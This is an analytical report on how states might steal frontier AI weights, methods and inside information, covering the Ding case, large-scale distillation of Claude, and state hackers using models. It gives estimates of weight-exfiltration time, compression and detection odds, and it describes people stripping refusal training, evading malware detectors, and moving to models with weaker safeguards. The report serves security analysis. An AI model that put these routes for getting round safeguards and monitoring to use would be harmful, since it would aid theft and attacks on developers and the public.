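Ding pasted information from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. The Justice Department counts more than 2,000 pages that contained trade secrets. The government puts the total he transferred at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

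While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document, according to which the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card several times, which prosecutors said was meant to make Ding appear to be at the office.

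In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. People still describe him as convicted of stealing for China's benefit, which is no longer correct.

The espionage charges required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended his theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. They cited his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and evidence that he wanted to work with two Chinese state-controlled organisations. But that evidence dated from September 2023 or later, months after he had finished copying the files to his cloud account. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had presented the download to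 the jury as a theft.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In his view, the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The finding concerns what prosecutors proved, so it doesn't rule out a connection they missed. Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they would not have shown that Chinese intelligence was involved, because Chhabria had held in an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News Service, that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

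Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing his conviction. The US State Department has also sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without having to convince a jury.

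The case is good evidence that states have easier routes than hacking. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, although at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Either way, one engineer spent about a year copying some of the most valuable plans of a company known for good security. An intelligence service that recruited such a person could presumably get at least as much. But Ding was caught, and his case gives no indication of how many others have stolen secrets without being caught.

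North Korea directs remote workers who become insiders at the companies that hire them. According to TechInformed, the Justice Department said in June 2025 that these workers had fraudulently obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, and the FBI warned that some had used their access to take proprietary data. Neither claim is specific to frontier AI developers.

### Copying through customer accounts

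American developers most often accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models. Developers commonly distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distils them secretly, on a large scale and against their terms.

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic described campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models, according to Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo about industrial-scale efforts to distil American models. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) quotes him as blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". That phrase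 does not specify whether the Chinese government directed those entities. China rejected the allegations.

The memo had some practical consequences. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors that extract important technical features from closed American models.

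On 10 September Anthropic published a much larger set of accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names seven companies based in China and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
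| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to compare the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no count for the other two companies. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its users' conversations.

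Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through resellers, which open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or access keys taken from legitimate customers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The companies particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude works through before it answers. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning, because a full record is more useful for training another model. Anthropic says several of the companies found ways to get the full version.

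One campaign would interest a hacking unit directly. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, its most capable model on general sale, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A company can distil only a model that it can query, so a developer can prevent this kind of copying by restricting access, though it would lose sales.

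Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions. It can see account records and the content of requests, which is far better evidence than most victims of a break-in have. But it is judging its competitors, and outsiders can't check the records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report.

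The counts also don't measure how much the companies gained from using Claude. Some of the requests served other purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and gave the customers its answers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help write software for building models. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation with fewer exchanges than these produced significant improvements. The companies therefore probably benefited, though this doesn't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

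The accusations, even if all true, would not make these companies state hacking units. They had an obvious commercial reason to copy a better product, and Anthropic does not say that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns. Anthropic says that DeepSeek passed on work on a case-management system for a Chinese police force, and that Moonshot's requests included military surveillance images. This makes government direction less likely, because a Chinese intelligence service would hardly have sent such material to an American company. The government could still ask the companies for what they collected.

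### State hackers as customers

State units also use American models as tools. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking team whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that read Microsoft's email. The team used Claude at nearly every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a system the team built that detected when security products had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until they stopped flagging it.

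This was misuse of Anthropic's product, and Anthropic does not report that the team tried to get into its systems. Using the product meant that an American company could see the group's tools, its targets and some of what it stole. The group either accepted that risk or underestimated it. If the attribution is right, hackers from one of the world's most skilled services were willing to give up a good deal of secrecy for speed. They might be much more careful in an operation against an AI developer itself.

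State hacking units' use of Claude also gives states a reason to want their own copy. If a unit ran a stolen model on its own computers, the developer could not see the unit's work or ban its accounts.

### What the lack of a confirmed theft means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft by a state as of December 2025, and none seems to have been confirmed since. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would have been to become public.

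Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier developer's weights at 50%. If such a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of any confirmation should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall to about 47%. The starting figure is arbitrary, but the gap between the two results shows why people who disagree about how well states can keep a theft secret draw different conclusions from the same news.

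Thefts by criminals are probably fairly likely to become public, because criminals often publish or threaten to publish what they take in order to get paid. Thefts by a top state unit are probably much less likely to become public, because the unit gains nothing from publicity.

A victim's legal position also affects whether the public learns of a breach. Microsoft announced the Russian intrusion within a week of detecting it, in a filing under American rules that require listed companies to disclose serious breaches. OpenAI was a private company in 2023 and thought it didn't need to tell anyone outside. The public learned of that breach about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to a reporter. Silence from a listed company is therefore somewhat more reassuring than silence from a private one, although a listed company may also have missed a theft or decided it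 wasn't serious enough to report.

The distillation campaigns are weak, indirect evidence that no Chinese service had stolen the weights of the targeted Claude models and passed them to Alibaba. Alibaba would have had less reason to send Claude 151 million requests through fraudulent accounts if it already had a copy. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about whether a service had stolen the weights and kept them for its own use.

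## What a state would gain from stolen model weights

How much a state would gain from stolen weights depends on what the files contain and what it takes to use them.

### Why weights are worth so much

A model's weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training it. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes weights as holding a developer's investment "in a compact, executable form". RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor) and a rumour that its training data exceeded 10 terabytes. A state that wanted to rebuild the model would have to pay for all of this again, and would also need OpenAI's methods. If it stole the weights instead, it would need only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture,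 which is the plan of how its parts connect.

A state running its own copy would also escape the developer's monitoring, filters and bans. These measures require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A stolen copy would still have the developer's training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

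The state could also train the model further on its secret material, such as intercepted messages or the source code of a target's software.

### What the thief still needs

The architecture is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. RAND thinks it is harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

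The thief also needs serving software, which spreads a model across many chips and shares those chips among users. Free programs do this for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and skilled engineers could probably adapt one. The stolen model might run more slowly than it does for its developer, and the thief would have to rebuild any tools the model used to browse the web or run code. China has plenty of engineers who could do this, while North Korea and Iran would probably find it harder.

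The need for secrecy limits how widely a state can use stolen weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy was made. It found that the marks survived further training, but did not test them against a thief trying to remove them. A developer that obtained a marked copy could show that the model was stolen and perhaps work out how. A state that wanted to avoid this would keep its copy within a small, trusted group, and so give up most of its commercial value.

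### How much computing a theft saves

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, unless a great many people use it. The size of the difference depends on several things that developers keep secret, so the example below relies on assumptions:

- The model uses 500 billion parameters for each token it reads or writes. Each parameter takes about two calculations, so each token takes about 1 trillion.
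- Each user gets through 10,000 tokens a day. Each agent, a copy of the model that works through long tasks by itself, gets through 10 million.
- Each chip can do up to 1,000 trillion calculations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. It reaches 40% of that speed in training and 10% when running the finished model.
- Training takes 100 days.

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion calculations and training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 trillion trillion. It labels both figures speculative.

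| Task | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Serving 1 million users, or running 1,000 agents | About 1,200 |
| Serving 10 million users, or running 10,000 agents | About 12,000 |
| Serving 100 million users, or running 100,000 agents | About 116,000 |
| Training a model like GPT-5 | About 19,000 |
| Training a model like Grok 4 | About 145,000 |

To run 1,000 agents, a state would need about 6% of the chips required to train GPT-5, or less than 1% of those required for Grok 4. To serve 100 million people, it would need nearly as many chips as were used to train Grok 4. These figures leave out the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final training run, so they understate what a thief saves.

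The table also helps assess the common objection that stolen weights are of little use to a country without enough chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. China therefore couldn't offer a stolen model as widely as an American company could, and Russia would be in a worse position. The shortage matters more if developers increasingly improve results by letting models work longer on each task, as Ord expects they might.

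But an intelligence service doesn't need to serve 100 million users. On the same assumptions, about 2,800 chips would be enough to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model that Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 trillion trillion calculations to train. Running 1,000 agents on a stolen model would take fewer than half as many chips. The objection is therefore a good reply to the fear that one theft would let China overtake the whole American AI industry, but not to the fear that a hacking unit or an army would use a stolen model.

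Money is even less of an obstacle. AISI tested how far models could get by themselves in a simulated attack on a company's network. An attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. An attempt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro that used the same number of tokens cost an estimated $1.19, though that model got less far. A state would therefore have little reason to use a stolen model on tasks that a freely available one could do.

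### File size and transfer time

RAND says the size of frontier models helps defenders because it makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The time a thief needs to send a model out over a network is the model's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Brown and colleagues give the example of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes. Sending it out would take eight hours at 1 gigabit per second and 33 days at 10 megabits per second.

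A developer can limit the rate of outgoing data, but the limit must be high enough for customers to receive their answers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 24 trillion bits a day in total. At that rate, the whole model could be transferred in a little over a day. A thief couldn't use all of that capacity without disrupting the service. If a thief could use 1% of it unnoticed, the transfer would take 120 days.

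A slow transfer gives the developer more time to catch the thief. If the chance of detection is the same each day, p, then the chance of finishing a T-day transfer unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief would complete a 120-day transfer only about 30% of the time. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a developer that noticed the theft late might still prevent most of the loss.

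Compression weakens this protection. In January 2026 Brown and colleagues reported that a thief could make the files 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. With files 16 times smaller, the 120-day transfer would take 7.5 days, and the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 30% to about 93%.

The evidence for the higher end of that range is thin. The researchers measured performance after compression only in small models. With about 16-fold compression, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 65.5% even with only about fivefold compression, but the researchers used less computing to restore it. The figures above 100 are based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a larger model, not on tests of what that model could still do. Brown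 and colleagues think bigger models may be easier to compress, but nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

The calculation also depends heavily on how well the developer monitors its network. Brown and colleagues assume a daily detection chance of only 0.1%. At that rate, a thief would complete the 120-day uncompressed transfer about 89% of the time. Video services also offer much more cover, because each user might receive more than 38,000 times as much data as a text user. The researchers suggest keeping the servers that hold the weights separate from those that send pictures and video.

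Limits on network traffic don't stop someone inside the building from copying the weights, since 3.6 terabytes of them fits on a portable drive. Developers also run their models in rented and shared data centres, as *CloakLM* points out, so a thief may have several copies to choose from. A finished model's weights stay the same across millions of requests, so a thief can collect them in pieces over time.

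### Models that can hack

A model with strong hacking ability would be especially valuable to a state hacking unit because the unit could use it immediately in its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI limits access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

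Such limits make theft more attractive to everyone outside the group, who can neither rent nor distill the withheld abilities. The small number of chips needed also suits a hacking unit, as does the need for secrecy, since the unit already works in secret.

How much a unit would gain depends on how good it already is. The best units have skilled staff and their own supply of zero-days, so a stolen model would mainly let them attack more targets at once. A weaker unit might gain abilities it never had. AISI's test results may overstate what a model can do against a well-guarded target, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

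A model that could break encryption would be even more valuable to a state. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. American agencies said in December 2026 that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". It is unclear how significant they are, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report.

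The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If a stolen model found a practical way to break a common form of encryption, a state could read years of stored messages, and upgrading the encryption later would not protect them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal the code-breaking methods themselves. A description of a method would be far smaller than a model, so limits on outgoing data would hardly slow its theft.

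### How long the gain lasts

Stolen models become outdated quickly, so a state might do better to wait until it can download an equally good open-weight model. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

That average comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

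Even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers don't always release their best models. A thief who took an unreleased model would start with a longer lead.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be similar or slightly longer. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw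 in two closed models in April 2026.

A four-month lead is of little use to a state that adopts new technology slowly. A ministry that takes a year to approve software would gain almost nothing from stealing a model, and neither would a weapons programme that freezes its designs years in advance. A company that received a stolen model from its government would soon have to compete with free ones. The theft also takes time, and in the 120-day example most of a four-month lead would be gone before the last part of the file arrived. Compression shortens the transfer, so it makes a stolen model more valuable as well as easier to steal.

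A hacking unit can do a lot in four months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A state wouldn't need a stolen model for this, but the case shows how much an attacker can do before an update arrives. A stronger model might do the same with flaws that open-weight models can't yet exploit.

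AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available to everyone. A state with a stolen copy could attack at the start of that period instead of the end. A unit that used the stolen model to break into many networks in four months might also keep its access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, long after the model was out of date.

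A short lead would also matter more if the stolen model could speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, former AI adviser to President Trump, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". A theft could close a gap of that size as soon as the copy was running. The gap would open again with the developer's next model, unless the thief had used the stolen one to speed up its own research.

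## What a state would gain from algorithms and inside information

Stolen weights would give a state one model. It would need the developer's methods to build models as good as the developer's later ones. It might also want to know what the developer plans to do next, which could be easier to obtain than the weights or the methods.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, into three kinds:

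- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. Examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and better ways of cleaning training data.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Some of them teach a model to follow instructions.
- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. Examples include storing its parameters less precisely and writing software that lets it use tools.

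Their definition covers both an idea and the code that implements it. It excludes weights, raw training data and general knowledge that is already public.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would gain from it. They suggest imagining a thief who learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before it was published. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly.

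The table applies the six properties to that case. The last column is inferred from how the method works.

| Property | Question | RLHF before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much would a thief have to copy? | The central idea fits in a paragraph, but a working version also needs code, training settings and instructions for the people who compare answers |
| Access | Who at the developer needs to know it? | A small research team at first, then many engineers and contractors once a product depends on it |
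| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | Draft papers, code, written instructions and researchers' memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Customers would notice a more helpful model but couldn't easily tell what had changed |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models? | Yes, on almost any large language model |
| Shelf life | How long does it give an advantage? | Developers used it for years, but a thief would have had an exclusive advantage only until others published or rediscovered it |

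RLHF would therefore have been easy to steal and widely useful. A state that stole it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though the theft alone would not have given it a usable model. The improvement could be large. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

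The timing weakens the example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in June 2017, when they used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Nobody had a modern large language model yet, so a thief who took the idea before it was published would have had little to use it on. By the time its value for language models was clear, the method had been public for years. A thief would have gained more from the practical details that OpenAI worked out later. To choose its targets well, an intelligence service needs advisers who can recognise an important idea before most of the field does.

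Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to protect.

### What a few months of methods are worth

Researchers often measure progress in methods by how much less computing power a developer needs to get the same result. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that amount halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. If a thief obtained m months of progress it didn't already know, the gain would be equivalent to multiplying its computing power by 2^(m/8). That is a factor of 2 for eight months of progress, about 2.8 for a year, and 8 for two years.

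If a state gained eight months of algorithmic progress through theft, a training run that would have cost it $500 million would cost $250 million. It could also spend the full $500 million and get a better model.

A rival already knows much of what it might steal, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and have similar ideas independently. If it had half of a year's algorithmic progress, stealing the other half would make its computing power only about 1.7 times as effective.

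The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to an estimate given by 80,000 Hours. To make up for that through better methods alone, China would need four doublings in efficiency beyond what it already has, or 32 months of progress at one doubling every eight months. Aschenbrenner suggested that secret methods could be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power. At his rate of threefold progress a year, that would take a lead of about two to four years. If Chinese developers are only four months behind on methods, stealing the difference would be equivalent to multiplying their computing power by about 1.4.

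### How uncertain the rate is

The eight-month figure is based on models that are now several years old. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares it with three other estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, made by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests. The table converts all five estimates to the same units.

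| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range | Value of eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 1.9 times |
| Computing power to train image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | 1.9 times |
| Cost of running open-weight models, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | 2.2 times |
| Training gains that are the same at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | Not given | 1.1 times |
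| Computing power to train language models, newer estimate | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3.3 times |

The first and third estimates are the kind people usually quote, and they roughly agree. Tadepalli combines the first four into a single rate of about 2.5x per year, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. But the individual estimates differ by a factor of about ten when expressed as growth rates.

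The newer estimate of sixfold progress is less certain than it looks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, Ho and colleagues had to know how much a model improves when only computing power changes. They had enough data to work this out for only three families of Meta's Llama models. The two older families implied progress of four or five times a year, while the newest implied 20 times. They distrust the newest family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it. An estimate of two- to threefold progress from eight months of improvements in methods therefore seems reasonable, though the true value could be well outside that range.

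### Why big developers gain the most

The lowest estimate in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to find out which methods produced the gains by training small models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing power, and their effects often overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times the efficiency of an older design, but the improvements together achieved only 7.9 times. A thief who collected many small improvements should therefore expect a smaller total gain than the developer's separate measurements suggest.

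Two changes accounted for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Steady averages can therefore hide very uneven progress. A spy might find an advance as important as the transformer in one eight-month period and only minor improvements in another.

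The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of leading models in 2017, but they extrapolated that figure from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. If the pattern holds for today's methods, the same stolen insight would help a state with a large data centre much more than one with a small laboratory.

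Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a thief needs enough chips, data and skilled staff to use stolen insights. Their growth estimates support this. They estimate that the computing power used for leading models grows about fivefold a year and that methods improve threefold, so a developer's effective computing power grows about 15-fold. A state that copied every new method but never added chips would get only the threefold growth, and would fall behind by another factor of five each year.

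China could use most kinds of insight, while Russia and North Korea would struggle to use a new method for training the largest models. They could still use many post-training and inference insights, which take few resources to apply to open-weight models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such insights could let even small teams get much more out of a public model. A state that couldn't use an insight itself could sell it or give it to an ally.

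The Chinese developer DeepSeek, often cited as proof that good methods can replace chips, shows that efficient methods can save a great deal of computing power and money, but it apparently needed a lot of chips to develop them. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run for V3, not the earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's success also suggests that China can discover many valuable methods without stealing them.

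### One model or the ability to build more

A state can use stolen weights immediately, whereas it must first apply a stolen method to a model. But it can then reuse the method on later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are more strategically valuable than any single model. This is most plausible for a country with a strong AI industry, while a hacking unit that wanted better tools soon would probably prefer the weights.

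A model's weights may reveal its design, but they are less likely to show how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed or how the developer kept a large training run stable. Knowing which experiments failed could save a rival months of work, even if it copied none of the successful techniques.

Comparisons with computing power can also understate the value of an insight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that better methods sometimes give models new kinds of ability instead of just making training cheaper. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They think the likely reason was the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

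Reasoning models show how quickly a visible idea can spread. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct. A spy who learned of it early would have gained mainly the months before o1-preview's release and some of the months DeepSeek spent working out the details. A training trick that is hard to notice might be worth less at first but stay secret for much longer.

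Inference insights could become especially valuable if AI systems start to do much of the research on AI. If a method halves the computing power each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Tadepalli modelled whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In 80% of the simulations, the efficiency of the AI systems limited acceleration more than the range of tasks they could do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, and its inputs are very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that inference insights could be an important gain for a country short of chips.

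### Discoveries that threaten encryption

AI developers also make discoveries that are unrelated to building better AI but could be valuable to a foreign government. For example, AI companies disclosed encryption weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December 2026 the NSA described these weaknesses, together with advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

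The agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. The agency also told them to isolate and monitor any systems they couldn't fix immediately, CBS News reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies publicly supported the call for stronger encryption, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

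American agencies said that the threat was not immediate and widespread, and Joseph Hall of the security company Quantum Secure Encryption told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government was not saying encryption was broken. The cryptography specialist Filippo Valsorda nevertheless thought the NSA's warning was unusual. The public can't judge the danger independently, because neither the government nor the companies have published the discoveries behind the warning.

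These discoveries are separate from one that Anthropic published two days earlier, which described a way quantum computers might attack even post-quantum encryption. A group that reviews such research considers that threat largely hypothetical. According to Hindustan Times, a US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery and declined to name the companies behind it. A foreign service can read Anthropic's published result, but it would have to steal or rediscover the unpublished ones.

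The reports do not describe any attempt to steal the discoveries. But foreign services would presumably want them, because reading other countries' messages is one of their main jobs. They would also want to know whether their own governments' encryption had the same weaknesses. Even a discovery too weak to use could show them which systems the NSA might soon be able to read.

The companies were right to tell the government, which could not have warned anyone otherwise. But spies who couldn't get into an AI developer might now try an agency that had received the details, or a contractor helping to fix the affected systems. The discoveries will lose much of their value as organisations upgrade, though they could still help spies read messages they have already collected.

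### Inside information about a developer

Foreign intelligence services probably also want strategic information, such as a developer's plans and weaknesses, but this is largely an inference from their usual work, because research on AI security mostly deals with weights and methods. Governments routinely ask their intelligence services how advanced a rival's weapons are and when new ones will be ready. American intelligence agencies already discuss China's AI ambitions in their public reports, and Chinese agencies very likely take a similar interest in American developers.

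The Russian intrusion into Microsoft provides some direct evidence. The hackers read executives' email to learn what Microsoft knew about them, and so stole strategic information from a company that develops AI, although nothing public indicates that they were after AI.

The table lists some of the information a foreign government might want. The uses and likely sources are inferences.

| Information | Possible use | People outside the research team who may know |
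|---|---|---|
| How close the developer is to a major advance | Deciding whether to speed up a national programme | Executives, board members and investors |
| Training schedule | Planning a theft for when a new model is ready | Data-centre staff and cloud providers |
| Chip supply | Estimating how large the next model could be | Chip makers, lenders and power companies |
| Security gaps | Choosing a way in | Outside testers, auditors and software suppliers |
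| Staff | Finding people to recruit or pressure | Recruiters, payroll firms and former colleagues |
| Government contracts | Learning which agencies use the models, and for what | Officials, lawyers and subcontractors |

Advance warning of a rival's breakthrough could be worth a great deal to a state, even if its spies never learned how the breakthrough worked. Suppose a government is considering a crash AI programme that would cost $10 billion. The programme would be worth $40 billion if a rival were close to a major advance, and nothing otherwise. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is close, the expected benefit is $8 billion, which is less than the cost, so it should not go ahead.

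A perfectly reliable spy would let the government start the programme only when it was needed. On average, that would be worth $6 billion, or 20% of the $30 billion net benefit. A spy who was right only 80% of the time would report that the rival was close in 32% of cases, and half of those reports would be correct. Acting on them would still be worth about $3.2 billion on average, more than three times RAND's budget ceiling for an OC5 operation. The numbers in the example are invented, but they show why a government might pay a lot for information that contains no usable technology.

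The real value of inside information is probably often lower. Developers announce many of their plans, and outsiders can learn about large data centres from building permits and satellite pictures. A developer's managers may not know how close they are to an advance, their forecasts can be too optimistic, and plans change when a training run fails. A foreign intelligence service would therefore gain most from information that a developer has reason to hide, such as disappointing test results, a serious security weakness or an unannounced military contract.

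Most strategic information is easier to steal than model weights. A thief who wants weights must reach the systems that store or run the model and get a very large file out, but one executive's email account, or access to a law firm or supplier, may be enough to steal a developer's plans. A one-megabyte memo would transfer in less than a second at a rate that would take 33 days to move a 3.6-terabyte model.

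A state is also likely to seek strategic information first in a larger operation. Before trying to steal weights, it would want to know where the developer keeps them, who can reach them and when the next model will be ready. It would need similar information to recruit an engineer or sabotage a training run. The hackers who broke into Microsoft followed this order, using what they found in the company's emails to reach some of its source code.

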